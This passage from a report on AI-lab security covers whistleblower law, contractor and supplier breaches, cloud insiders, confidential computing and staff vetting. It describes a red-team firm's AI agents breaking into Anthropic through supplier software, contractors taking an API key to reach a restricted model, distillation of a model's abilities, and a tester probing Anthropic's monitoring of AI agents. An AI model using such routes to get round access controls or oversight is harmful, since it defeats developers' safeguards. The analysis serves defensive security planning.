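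SB 53's rule on proof helps employees who sue over a dismissal. They need to show only that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of the law, though employees can also sue for damages.

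SB 53 would not protect the OpenAI researchers for what they told METR, because it covers reports only to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. It might protect Korbak's internal warnings, if he had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a catastrophic danger. The law also omits contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier draft, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, so the law does not protect some of the people best placed to notice a problem.

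The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect warnings about security weaknesses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill might therefore protect a memo like Aschenbrenner's.

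Grassley tried in September to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November 2026. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections but would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could weaken SB 53.

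### Reporting channels as a security measure

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting channels among their security measures. An employee who trusts an internal channel has less reason to take a secret to a journalist, and can use the same channel to report a colleague who is copying files. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

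SB 53 requires large developers to give qualifying employees an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any who are accused in the report.

It is difficult for a whistleblower to stay anonymous when few people know the secret involved. If only four engineers understand a training method, a report describing its flaws must have come from one of them or from someone they told. The developer could let employees report to an outside law firm, which could investigate several teams at once so that its questions did not point to one person. The firm would also hold the secret, and would need to protect it as carefully as the developer does.

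## Contractors and software suppliers

The auditors and law firms that handle a developer's secrets are a small part of the outside workforce with authorised access. Developers also hire people through other companies to write training examples, test models and clean offices, and they use software run by other companies for much of their daily business. These people and firms are insiders, although the developer may not know their names.

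### What each outside party can reach

| Outside party | Usual access | What this can reveal or open |
|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and expert-feedback workers | Tasks, marking guides and often a live model | What the developer wants its next model to do, and how it judges success |
| Model testers | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off; sometimes internal records | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail |
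| Consultants | Plans, budgets and the systems they advise on | Strategy, and sometimes technical design |
| Cleaners, caterers and guards | The building, often after hours | Whiteboards, papers, and places to hide a recorder |
| Chat software suppliers | Employees' messages and attached files | Informal accounts of methods and failed experiments |
| Code-hosting suppliers | Source code and its history | Working versions of methods, and passwords left there by mistake |
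| Analytics suppliers | Records of who uses a product and how | Customers' names and habits, but little about methods |
| Security software suppliers | Deep control over staff computers | Potentially anything on those computers |

Labelling work can reveal a lot about a developer's plans. Labellers write example answers, rank a model's attempts or mark them against a guide, and the developer trains on the results. Suppose a developer orders 20,000 tasks in which accountants correct a model's spreadsheets, and supplies a guide to what counts as a good correction. An accountant who completes 50 tasks can guess that the developer is planning a product for finance departments. The supplier's project manager also sees the size of the order, the price and how the model's scores change from week to week. A rival with that information could place a similar order.

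Suppliers of security software learn little about AI from their products, but those products have the most power over a developer's computers. They typically run on every staff laptop, can inspect any file, and update themselves. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update did not steal any data, but a malicious one could have reached the same machines.

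### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up only a few months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems through third-party business software. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outside researchers to find flaws in Anthropic's systems. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

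Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' replies.

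The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia, citing a Washington Post report. Both have an interest in how the incident is portrayed, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity to federal agencies and Anthropic is preparing to go public.

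The contents of the Slack messages matter more than how many systems Cathedral entered, but neither side has disclosed them publicly. Most office chat is worthless to a rival, but an explanation of why a training run failed would be useful. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when an outsider took details about GPT-4 from its systems. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, The Indian Express reported. Those channels could still have exposed sensitive information if employees discussed the model's design there. Employees also worried that OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

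Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. There is no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but said the problem was common across the industry.

OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that recorded how people used the website for OpenAI's API. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through this API. The dataset contained API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. The attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect scam emails.

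### Scale AI and Mercor

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had exposed its customers' plans by keeping project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Reporters found 85 of them, with thousands of pages about work for Meta, Google and xAI, including instructions that Google had marked confidential. Other files listed workers' private email addresses. Scale said it would investigate, and disabled public sharing from its systems. Business Insider did not report that any rival had read the documents, but a rival could have done so without leaving much trace.

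Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to steal passwords and other credentials. The maintainers removed the code within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

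Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan wrote that reports of the breach exposing customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. Meta nevertheless suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

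The breach also exposed data about Mercor's contractors. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material. Screenshots taken to monitor workers may also show the customer's confidential tasks, which creates another copy of that information.

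### Contractors who reached Mythos

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online chat group began using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. Bloomberg reported that the group guessed where to find the model using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. According to Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously since its announcement, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

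Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same event. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models outside their assigned tasks, and they could have used Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

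Even without the weights, people who can use a model freely may copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered this the main worry about the incident. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack includes about 10,000 transcripts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Five people could reach that number in two weeks by collecting about 143 transcripts each per day, which is easy with a script. There is no public evidence that the contractors tried.

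### Why outside access is harder to control

Contracting adds people who could leak a method and makes it harder for the developer to know who they are. A labelling company may hire through another agency, and it will use software that the developer didn't choose. Tom's Hardware traced the Mythos incident from Anthropic to Mercor and then to LiteLLM. Anthropic could have checked Mercor carefully without examining LiteLLM.

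Suppliers also serve several rivals at once. This is efficient, because a company that has already recruited 500 cardiologists can offer them to every developer. But a thief who breaks into one supplier may learn about several developers, and the supplier's own staff can compare those developers' methods. A competitor can also buy a stake in a supplier. Google had shared its plans with Scale AI when Scale was independent. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

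Vetting is often weaker as well. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to Claude models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and only the outside suppliers had vetted them. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons were mistakenly off for this traffic. In a later review, Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. But it concedes in its risk report that someone seeking help with such weapons could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers, for example as a "red-teamer", who is paid to try to make the model misbehave. Remote piecework also makes it easier to apply under a false identity.

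Contract workers can keep their access after they leave because the developer depends on the supplier to report departures. If 5% of 50,000 workers left each month and suppliers took ten days to tell the developer, about 830 people who no longer worked on its projects would have live accounts at any time. Few would misuse them, but unused accounts are attractive to thieves because nobody notices odd activity on them.

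### Limiting accounts and data

A developer can give each contractor an account that works for only one project and expires when it ends. Such accounts would have helped in the Mythos case if the platform had restricted every key to the models each worker needed. Expiry alone would have helped less, because the contractors might have used the same flaw to get another key. A secret location offers little protection once someone can guess it, so the system has to check users' permissions each time they seek access.

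Limits on data matter as much as limits on accounts. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel random identifiers instead of names and email addresses, the thief would have gotten little more than browser statistics. A developer can also stop a sales application from reading research channels and delete meeting transcripts after a few weeks. Such limits might not have kept Cathedral out, but they would have left less for it to find. The drawback is that employees can lose access to old messages and transcripts they use to remember why they made a decision.

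The same approach is harder to apply to labelling companies, which need the marking guide to do the work. A developer can keep the guide on its own system and let workers read it there, instead of sending the supplier files to store. That would probably have prevented the exposure of Scale's public documents. It would also have limited the loss at Mercor, except for anything the supplier's screenshots captured. But a worker can still photograph the screen or remember the instructions.

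### Contracts and audits

Contracts can require a supplier to screen workers, report departures within a day, get approval before subcontracting and disclose breaches quickly. Mixpanel discovered its breach by 9 November 2025 but did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November. A contractual deadline for sharing it might have let OpenAI warn its customers sooner. Compensation clauses are less useful, because a start-up may be unable to pay what a leading developer's methods are worth, and payment would not make the methods secret again.

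An audit checks whether the supplier does what it promised. A simple review of sharing settings would probably have found Scale's public documents, but an annual audit would almost certainly have missed malicious code that stayed in LiteLLM for only a few hours. Auditors may also rely on certificates from other firms. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, repeated an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from its own supplier, Delve. A false certificate could have discouraged customers from looking for weaknesses themselves, though it would not have caused the compromise.

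Audits also miss whatever nobody thought to include. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not treat the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk, although tens of thousands of people were using them. A developer therefore needs a complete list of the outside firms and people with access before it can decide which to inspect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal supply chain checks at ISL3. They advise organisations that may eventually need stronger protection to start planning for supplier verification early, because it can take years.

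### Separating suppliers

At ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also divide the supply chain into compartments. A developer might use one company for coding tasks, another for biology and a third for ordinary conversation, so that none sees the whole training programme.

Dividing work among several suppliers reduces the damage from a single breach but makes a breach more likely. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If one supplier holds all the material, there is a 5% chance that all of it is exposed. If the material is divided among three, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 14%, while the chance that all three are breached falls to about 1 in 8,000. The average share of the material exposed stays at 5%. Separation is therefore worthwhile mainly when the complete set of tasks reveals much more than each part, as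 when a spy combines answers collected at a conference.

The calculation assumes the breaches are independent. If all three suppliers had installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM, the same attack could have reached them all. A developer that wants to keep its suppliers separate has to check which software they share, and may have to stop them from passing work to the same subcontractor. It also has to keep its own systems separate. The people who found Mythos reportedly combined information leaked from one supplier with a contractor's access through what may have been another supplier.

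### Bringing the work in-house

Employing labellers directly would let a developer choose whom to hire and end their access when they leave. The workers on Anthropic's platforms generated about 133 million exchanges in 11 months. At two minutes each, that is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly 2,600 full-time jobs, so a developer would not need to employ 50,000 people. But a permanent staff that size could not cover as many languages and professions, and some specialists, such as cardiologists, may be happy to mark answers part-time but not want to leave their hospitals. It would be more practical to employ the people who write marking guides and handle the most sensitive projects, and to contract out the rest.

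Writing business software in-house is less attractive. Cathedral failed to get in directly, which suggests that Anthropic's own software was better defended than its suppliers', but this was one attempt over a few days. Building a payroll or chat system for a single company would take engineers away from other security work, and fewer outsiders would look for its flaws. Bringing work in-house would also leave the risk from employees, such as Linwei Ding at Google.

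Testing loses the most from moving in-house, because a developer's own staff cannot judge its models independently. Outsiders also find things that employees miss. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, ai.rud.is reports. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding ways around the models' safeguards than Anthropic's other testing channels. METR also criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. If an employee had made the same criticism, the public would have had less reason to believe that the company had listened.

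Separating testers from the developer's systems can also make the tests harder to supervise. Irregular, a testing company, ran cybersecurity evaluations of Claude on dedicated machines with no connection to Anthropic's internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic's secrets but put the tests outside much of its usual supervision. The machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company noticed until Anthropic added monitoring, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations with this kind of fault, all built by the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Using several testing companies would make it less likely that one firm's mistake affected every test.

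Most testers need only an account that lets them use the model, sometimes with its safeguards off, and a secure way to report what they find. They don't need to know how the developer trained the model or have a copy of its weights. Only a few, such as those who examine internal records or the monitoring system, need deeper access. A developer can vet those few as carefully as its own staff, which it could hardly do for 50,000 labellers.

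## Cloud providers and data centre staff

Few AI developers own enough computers for all their work, so they rent machines from cloud providers, which operate data centres for many customers. A provider whose computers run a model has a copy of the model's weights, which most testers never need. This makes the provider's staff insiders, even though the developer did not hire them.

### Who can reach a model on rented computers

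A provider typically uses a control program called a hypervisor to divide a physical computer into several virtual machines, and each customer rents its own to run software in. The provider controls the hypervisor, so an administrator with full privileges could read a model's weights directly from the computer's memory, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how providers run language models. Administrators may also be able to duplicate or reconfigure a virtual machine without logging in to it, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic.

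Support engineers normally have less access than administrators, but they may get more when something breaks and the customer wants a quick repair. Facility technicians replace failed drives and cables, so they can touch the machines and carry parts out of the building without needing a password. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone who controls the chips or the network between them may be able to read weights without breaking into the developer's software. Hardware suppliers could tamper with the machines before delivery.

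The provider itself can also become a threat, even if all its employees are honest. A rival of the developer may buy it, or a court may order it to hand over data. American courts can demand data that a US provider controls even if the provider stores it abroad. But even under a court order, a provider cannot hand over readable weights if it has no access to the keys needed to decrypt them.

Providers can restrict their own staff. Amazon says it designed its Nitro system, which runs its virtual machines, so that no Amazon operator can get into them, and it includes this promise in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check such a claim themselves, though Amazon did have the security firm NCC Group review it.

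### Microsoft's support engineers in China

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled the data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands for them. The data was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations.

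An engineer in China filed a request and met an escort on a video call, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the job from $18 an hour, and the listing required a clearance but described technical skills only as preferred. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

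Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests for safety. A former Microsoft vice president added that audit logs could reveal problems. Logs may deter an engineer who expects someone to read them, but an escort can't stop a harmful command they don't understand. A former manager said that hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly would have made the service too expensive.

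ProPublica did not identify any attack by the engineers, but said it was difficult to know whether there had been one. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system saw no extra threat from colleagues in other countries. But the legal scholar Jeremy Daum told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. This makes the location of support staff a concern, whatever their intentions.

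That July, Microsoft announced it would stop using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems. It said it had told the government about the escorts, but a Microsoft security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for government customers. In September the department banned support staff based in China and required escorts to understand the technology they supervise, ProPublica reported. Providers must also log each command and the names of both people involved.

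The case concerned military data, but an AI developer could have the same problem. Senior Defense Department officials did not know who was maintaining the department's systems, despite its strict rules and formal approval process. A developer has less power to impose such rules on a provider, but it can at least ask where support staff work and whether the people who supervise them understand the commands.

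### When the host is a competitor

Anthropic rents computers from several companies that build rival models. In the October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, it describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

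In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all the computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI, the developer of Grok, hosts the data centre, according to ITPro's *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*. xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Further agreements have raised Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion, with terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

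Anthropic has committed nearly $390 billion to these four competitors, almost half of its total computing commitments, which Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at roughly $800 billion. By November 2025, OpenAI had also agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, both of which develop their own models. Google mostly runs its models in its own data centres.

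A cloud provider that competes with its customer has more reason than other providers to want the customer's weights, but it would also risk a lot by taking them. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A proven theft would endanger that income and might scare off other customers, so theft by the company itself seems unlikely. An engineer at the provider who wants to impress its model-building team would risk much less.

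A host also learns useful information about a developer through legitimate access. In the earlier example of the researcher at a conference, an outsider needed the number of chips and the length of the training run to work out a secret method. The host can get both figures from its own records, and encrypting the weights does not hide them. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms. A provider can promise to keep such information from its own AI researchers, but the developer would find it hard to check whether the provider had kept that promise.

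A developer's cloud contracts affect how easily it can leave a host it no longer trusts. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. Its contract with SpaceX was easier to leave because either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But that clause also let SpaceX, a competitor, take the computers away.

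### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it protects data in storage and in transit but not in use. A chip has to multiply the model's actual weights, so they must be decrypted first. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large AI models.

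| Where the weights are | What ordinary encryption achieves | Who holds the key | Who may still read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | Makes a stolen drive or copied file unreadable | The provider or the developer | Anyone who can use the key |
| In transit | Hides them from people watching the network | The machines at each end | Anyone who controls either machine |
| In use | Nothing, unless the hardware also protects memory | The processor, if it has this feature | Without it, the host's administrators |

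Encryption makes it safer to store the weights on a cloud provider's drives, but the key then needs protection too. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, so limits on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months would not delay the theft of the key. A thief could also copy the encrypted weights first and wait years for a chance to get the key.

Developers keep encryption keys in a key management service, which uses or releases them only under set rules. The cloud provider's own service is the easiest choice, but the provider could bypass the rules, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps at another provider. The original provider then no longer controls the keys, but the developer has to build a secure service itself, which is difficult.

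The third option is to create the key inside the protected machine that runs the model and never let it leave. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This is hard because some protected machines have no permanent storage, so the key is lost if they shut down.

Wherever the key is stored, the developer can log each use of it. For especially dangerous models, the developer can also keep the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights.

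### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to protect weights in use by keeping them in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. When the key service is outside the protected machine, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves a small program for loading them. It records the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
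2. As the rented machine starts, it measures its software by computing a hash of each part, including the loading program.
3. The protected environment creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the hashes and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it. The host's network carries this message, but only the private key can open it.
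6. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the hypervisor and the host's administrators cannot read.

If an administrator at the host adds a line to the loading program to copy the weights to a drive, the program's hash changes and the key service does not release the key. The administrator can run the approved program instead, but it won't give them the weights.

This only works if the approved program is safe. It might contain a mistake that leaks the weights, or someone might have tampered with it while converting the source code into the version that runs. To detect tampering, the developer and the provider can each do the conversion and compare the results. If the developer later finds a flaw, it has to revoke the old version's access to the key, or an attacker could bring that version back.

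AI models also need protection on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory. If an accelerator lacks this support, the main processor has to send it the weights unencrypted. The developer then depends on other hardware controls or the host's hypervisor to prevent anyone else from accessing the accelerator.

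### What the developer still has to trust

The developer has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who stole the keys behind the hardware's signatures could forge an attestation. It also has to trust the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some recent processors that could have let a host's administrator undermine the integrity of a protected machine. AMD responded with a schedule of fixes. A key service can also fail, for example by accepting an attestation without properly checking its signature.

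The biggest remaining problem is that cloud providers have physical custody of the hardware. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software on rented machines, treats the host's hypervisor as untrusted but assumes that the host will not tamper with the hardware. The same company usually controls both, so a developer that adopts this design still has to trust the host's technicians, even as it protects itself from other staff at that company.

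In research published in 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of the protections in Intel and AMD processors. One team's equipment cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its members work. That is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of adversary, though the attacks also took expertise. Another team showed that its findings also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, SecurityWeek reported. A data centre technician already has physical access, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to get.

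Intel, AMD and Arm replied that their products do not aim to prevent physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel repeated this position about the later research in *TEE.fail* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes for a different problem that also required physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the vendors chose faster protection over resistance to physical attack. This choice is reasonable if customers understand it, but a developer told only that the provider cannot see its data may overestimate its security.

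Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not who can open its case. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that machines also prove which data centre they are in. This could catch someone running the model on a machine in an uncontrolled building, but not a dishonest technician in the expected data centre. Stopping such a technician requires locked enclosures, cameras and perhaps a two-person rule, under which nobody may work on sensitive machines alone.

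These precautions must cover many machines. If one copy of a model fills 16 chips, a data centre with 220,000 chips could hold 13,750 copies. A technician would need access to only one copy, though that copy would be spread across 16 chips.

### How far developers use it

Anthropic outlined its own design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). A small loading program decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, and it runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the system never handles readable weights, so the design restricts Anthropic's own engineers as well as the host's. But the features for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established. Anthropic called the work early and said it would rely on its providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Outsiders dispute whether Anthropic's security standard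 covers cloud staff.

Many of the products other companies have released mainly protect users' data. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which is designed to let its Gemini models process personal data without Google being able to see it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions it may run. The AI developer Cohere sells a similar service that aims to hide customers' prompts from both Cohere and its infrastructure provider, according to its *Security Model*.

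NVIDIA has published a design that focuses more on the weights. It would let a customer run a developer's model on the customer's own machines while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. The 2025 research is especially relevant to this design because the customer has physical custody of the machines.

No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that it runs its largest models entirely in protected memory on all its rented machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judged the technique practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones, because most systems protected only the main processor. A large model also has to move data between many machines, and engineers need to monitor it for faults. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, lists both among the problems designers must solve. *Private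 AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch protected services by mid-2027.

Most of this work concerns inference, the use of a finished model. During training, the weights change constantly and usually exist in readable form on the host's machines, so a developer that protects only inference is still exposed to the staff of the data centre where it trains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside protected machines as well, or securing the training machines as far as possible and destroying the readable copies afterwards.

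### Renting, leasing and owning

A developer can avoid some of these risks by controlling the data centre itself. It can also lease a building and run the machines inside, which gives it more control than renting from a cloud provider without the work of construction.

| | Cloud rental | Leased building | Owned data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hypervisor | The provider | Usually the developer | The developer |
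| Who employs the technicians | The provider | The landlord, the developer or a contractor | The developer or a contractor |
| Who controls entry | The provider | Landlord and developer, depending on the lease | The developer |
| Main drawback | A large outside workforce | Unclear responsibilities | Slow to build, and the developer must run its own security |

Besides its cloud contracts, Anthropic has announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres with Fluidstack, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. It will also have Google chips that it can run without Google's direct involvement, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Even at such sites, a developer may not own the chips it uses. Cape Fear Advisors describe a finance vehicle that bought Google chips and leases them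 to Anthropic. A developer therefore has to find out who owns the machines, who operates them and who can enter the building.

A developer that owns its data centre still faces insider risk, but many of the insiders are its own employees, whom it can vet and must also supervise. Large cloud providers have long experience of guarding buildings and maintaining machines, which a young AI company would have to acquire.

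Renting data centre capacity can have a security advantage over owning it if confidential computing works as intended. The host controls the machines and the developer holds the encryption keys, so a dishonest employee at either company may not be able to steal the weights alone. A developer that owns its data centre has to divide control of the machines and keys among its own staff. Neither arrangement prevents one person from stealing the weights today if a technician can defeat the hardware protections.

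Owning a data centre would probably not be enough for a developer to withstand attacks by the most capable states. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on RAND's highest security level, argued that AI developers, cloud companies and the US government would have to cooperate to reach that level. She also thought it would be very hard to persuade leading engineers to move to remote data centres, where a developer could more easily keep people and machines together.

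A developer might own machines for its most sensitive work and rent the rest. Research and training are more sensitive than serving a model to customers because they expose unfinished methods as well as weights, but they also use most of the computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. To do all its research on its own machines, Anthropic would have to own most of the computers it uses. It could more easily reserve the sites it controls for its largest training runs and its newest models.

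## Screening staff: nuclear laboratories, pathogen laboratories and AI companies

A developer that keeps its most sensitive work at sites it controls still has to decide whom to let in. Part of that decision is vetting, or checking a person's background and circumstances before or during access to sensitive work. Standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and previous jobs, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so they would miss a large gambling debt or a cousin in a foreign intelligence service. American nuclear and pathogen laboratories check much more, and their successes and failures suggest what AI developers could expect from doing the same.

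### What the laboratories check

A US security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and past addresses, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then apply the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. These cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers.

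Most of the guidelines concern signs of carelessness or things an adversary could use against the applicant, and few concern loyalty itself. A debt counts against an applicant partly because a spy could offer to pay it, and counts for less if the applicant is already repaying it. Officials weigh the whole record and refuse the clearance if they still have doubts.

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining American nuclear weapons, requires staff with access to the weapons or the material for making them to join its Human Reliability Program. Federal regulations describe the programme as a "system of continuous evaluation" (eCFR, title 10, part 712). The department checks these staff for illness and impaired judgement as well as disloyalty.

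Candidates for the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) first need a Q clearance, roughly the department's equivalent of top secret. According to eCFR's *General requirements for HRP certification*, they then need a supervisory review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, all of which the department repeats every year. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before scheduled work. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie detector test. Any doubt counts against the candidate. Doctors may assess someone more than once a year, according to the department's *What Is the HRP?*.

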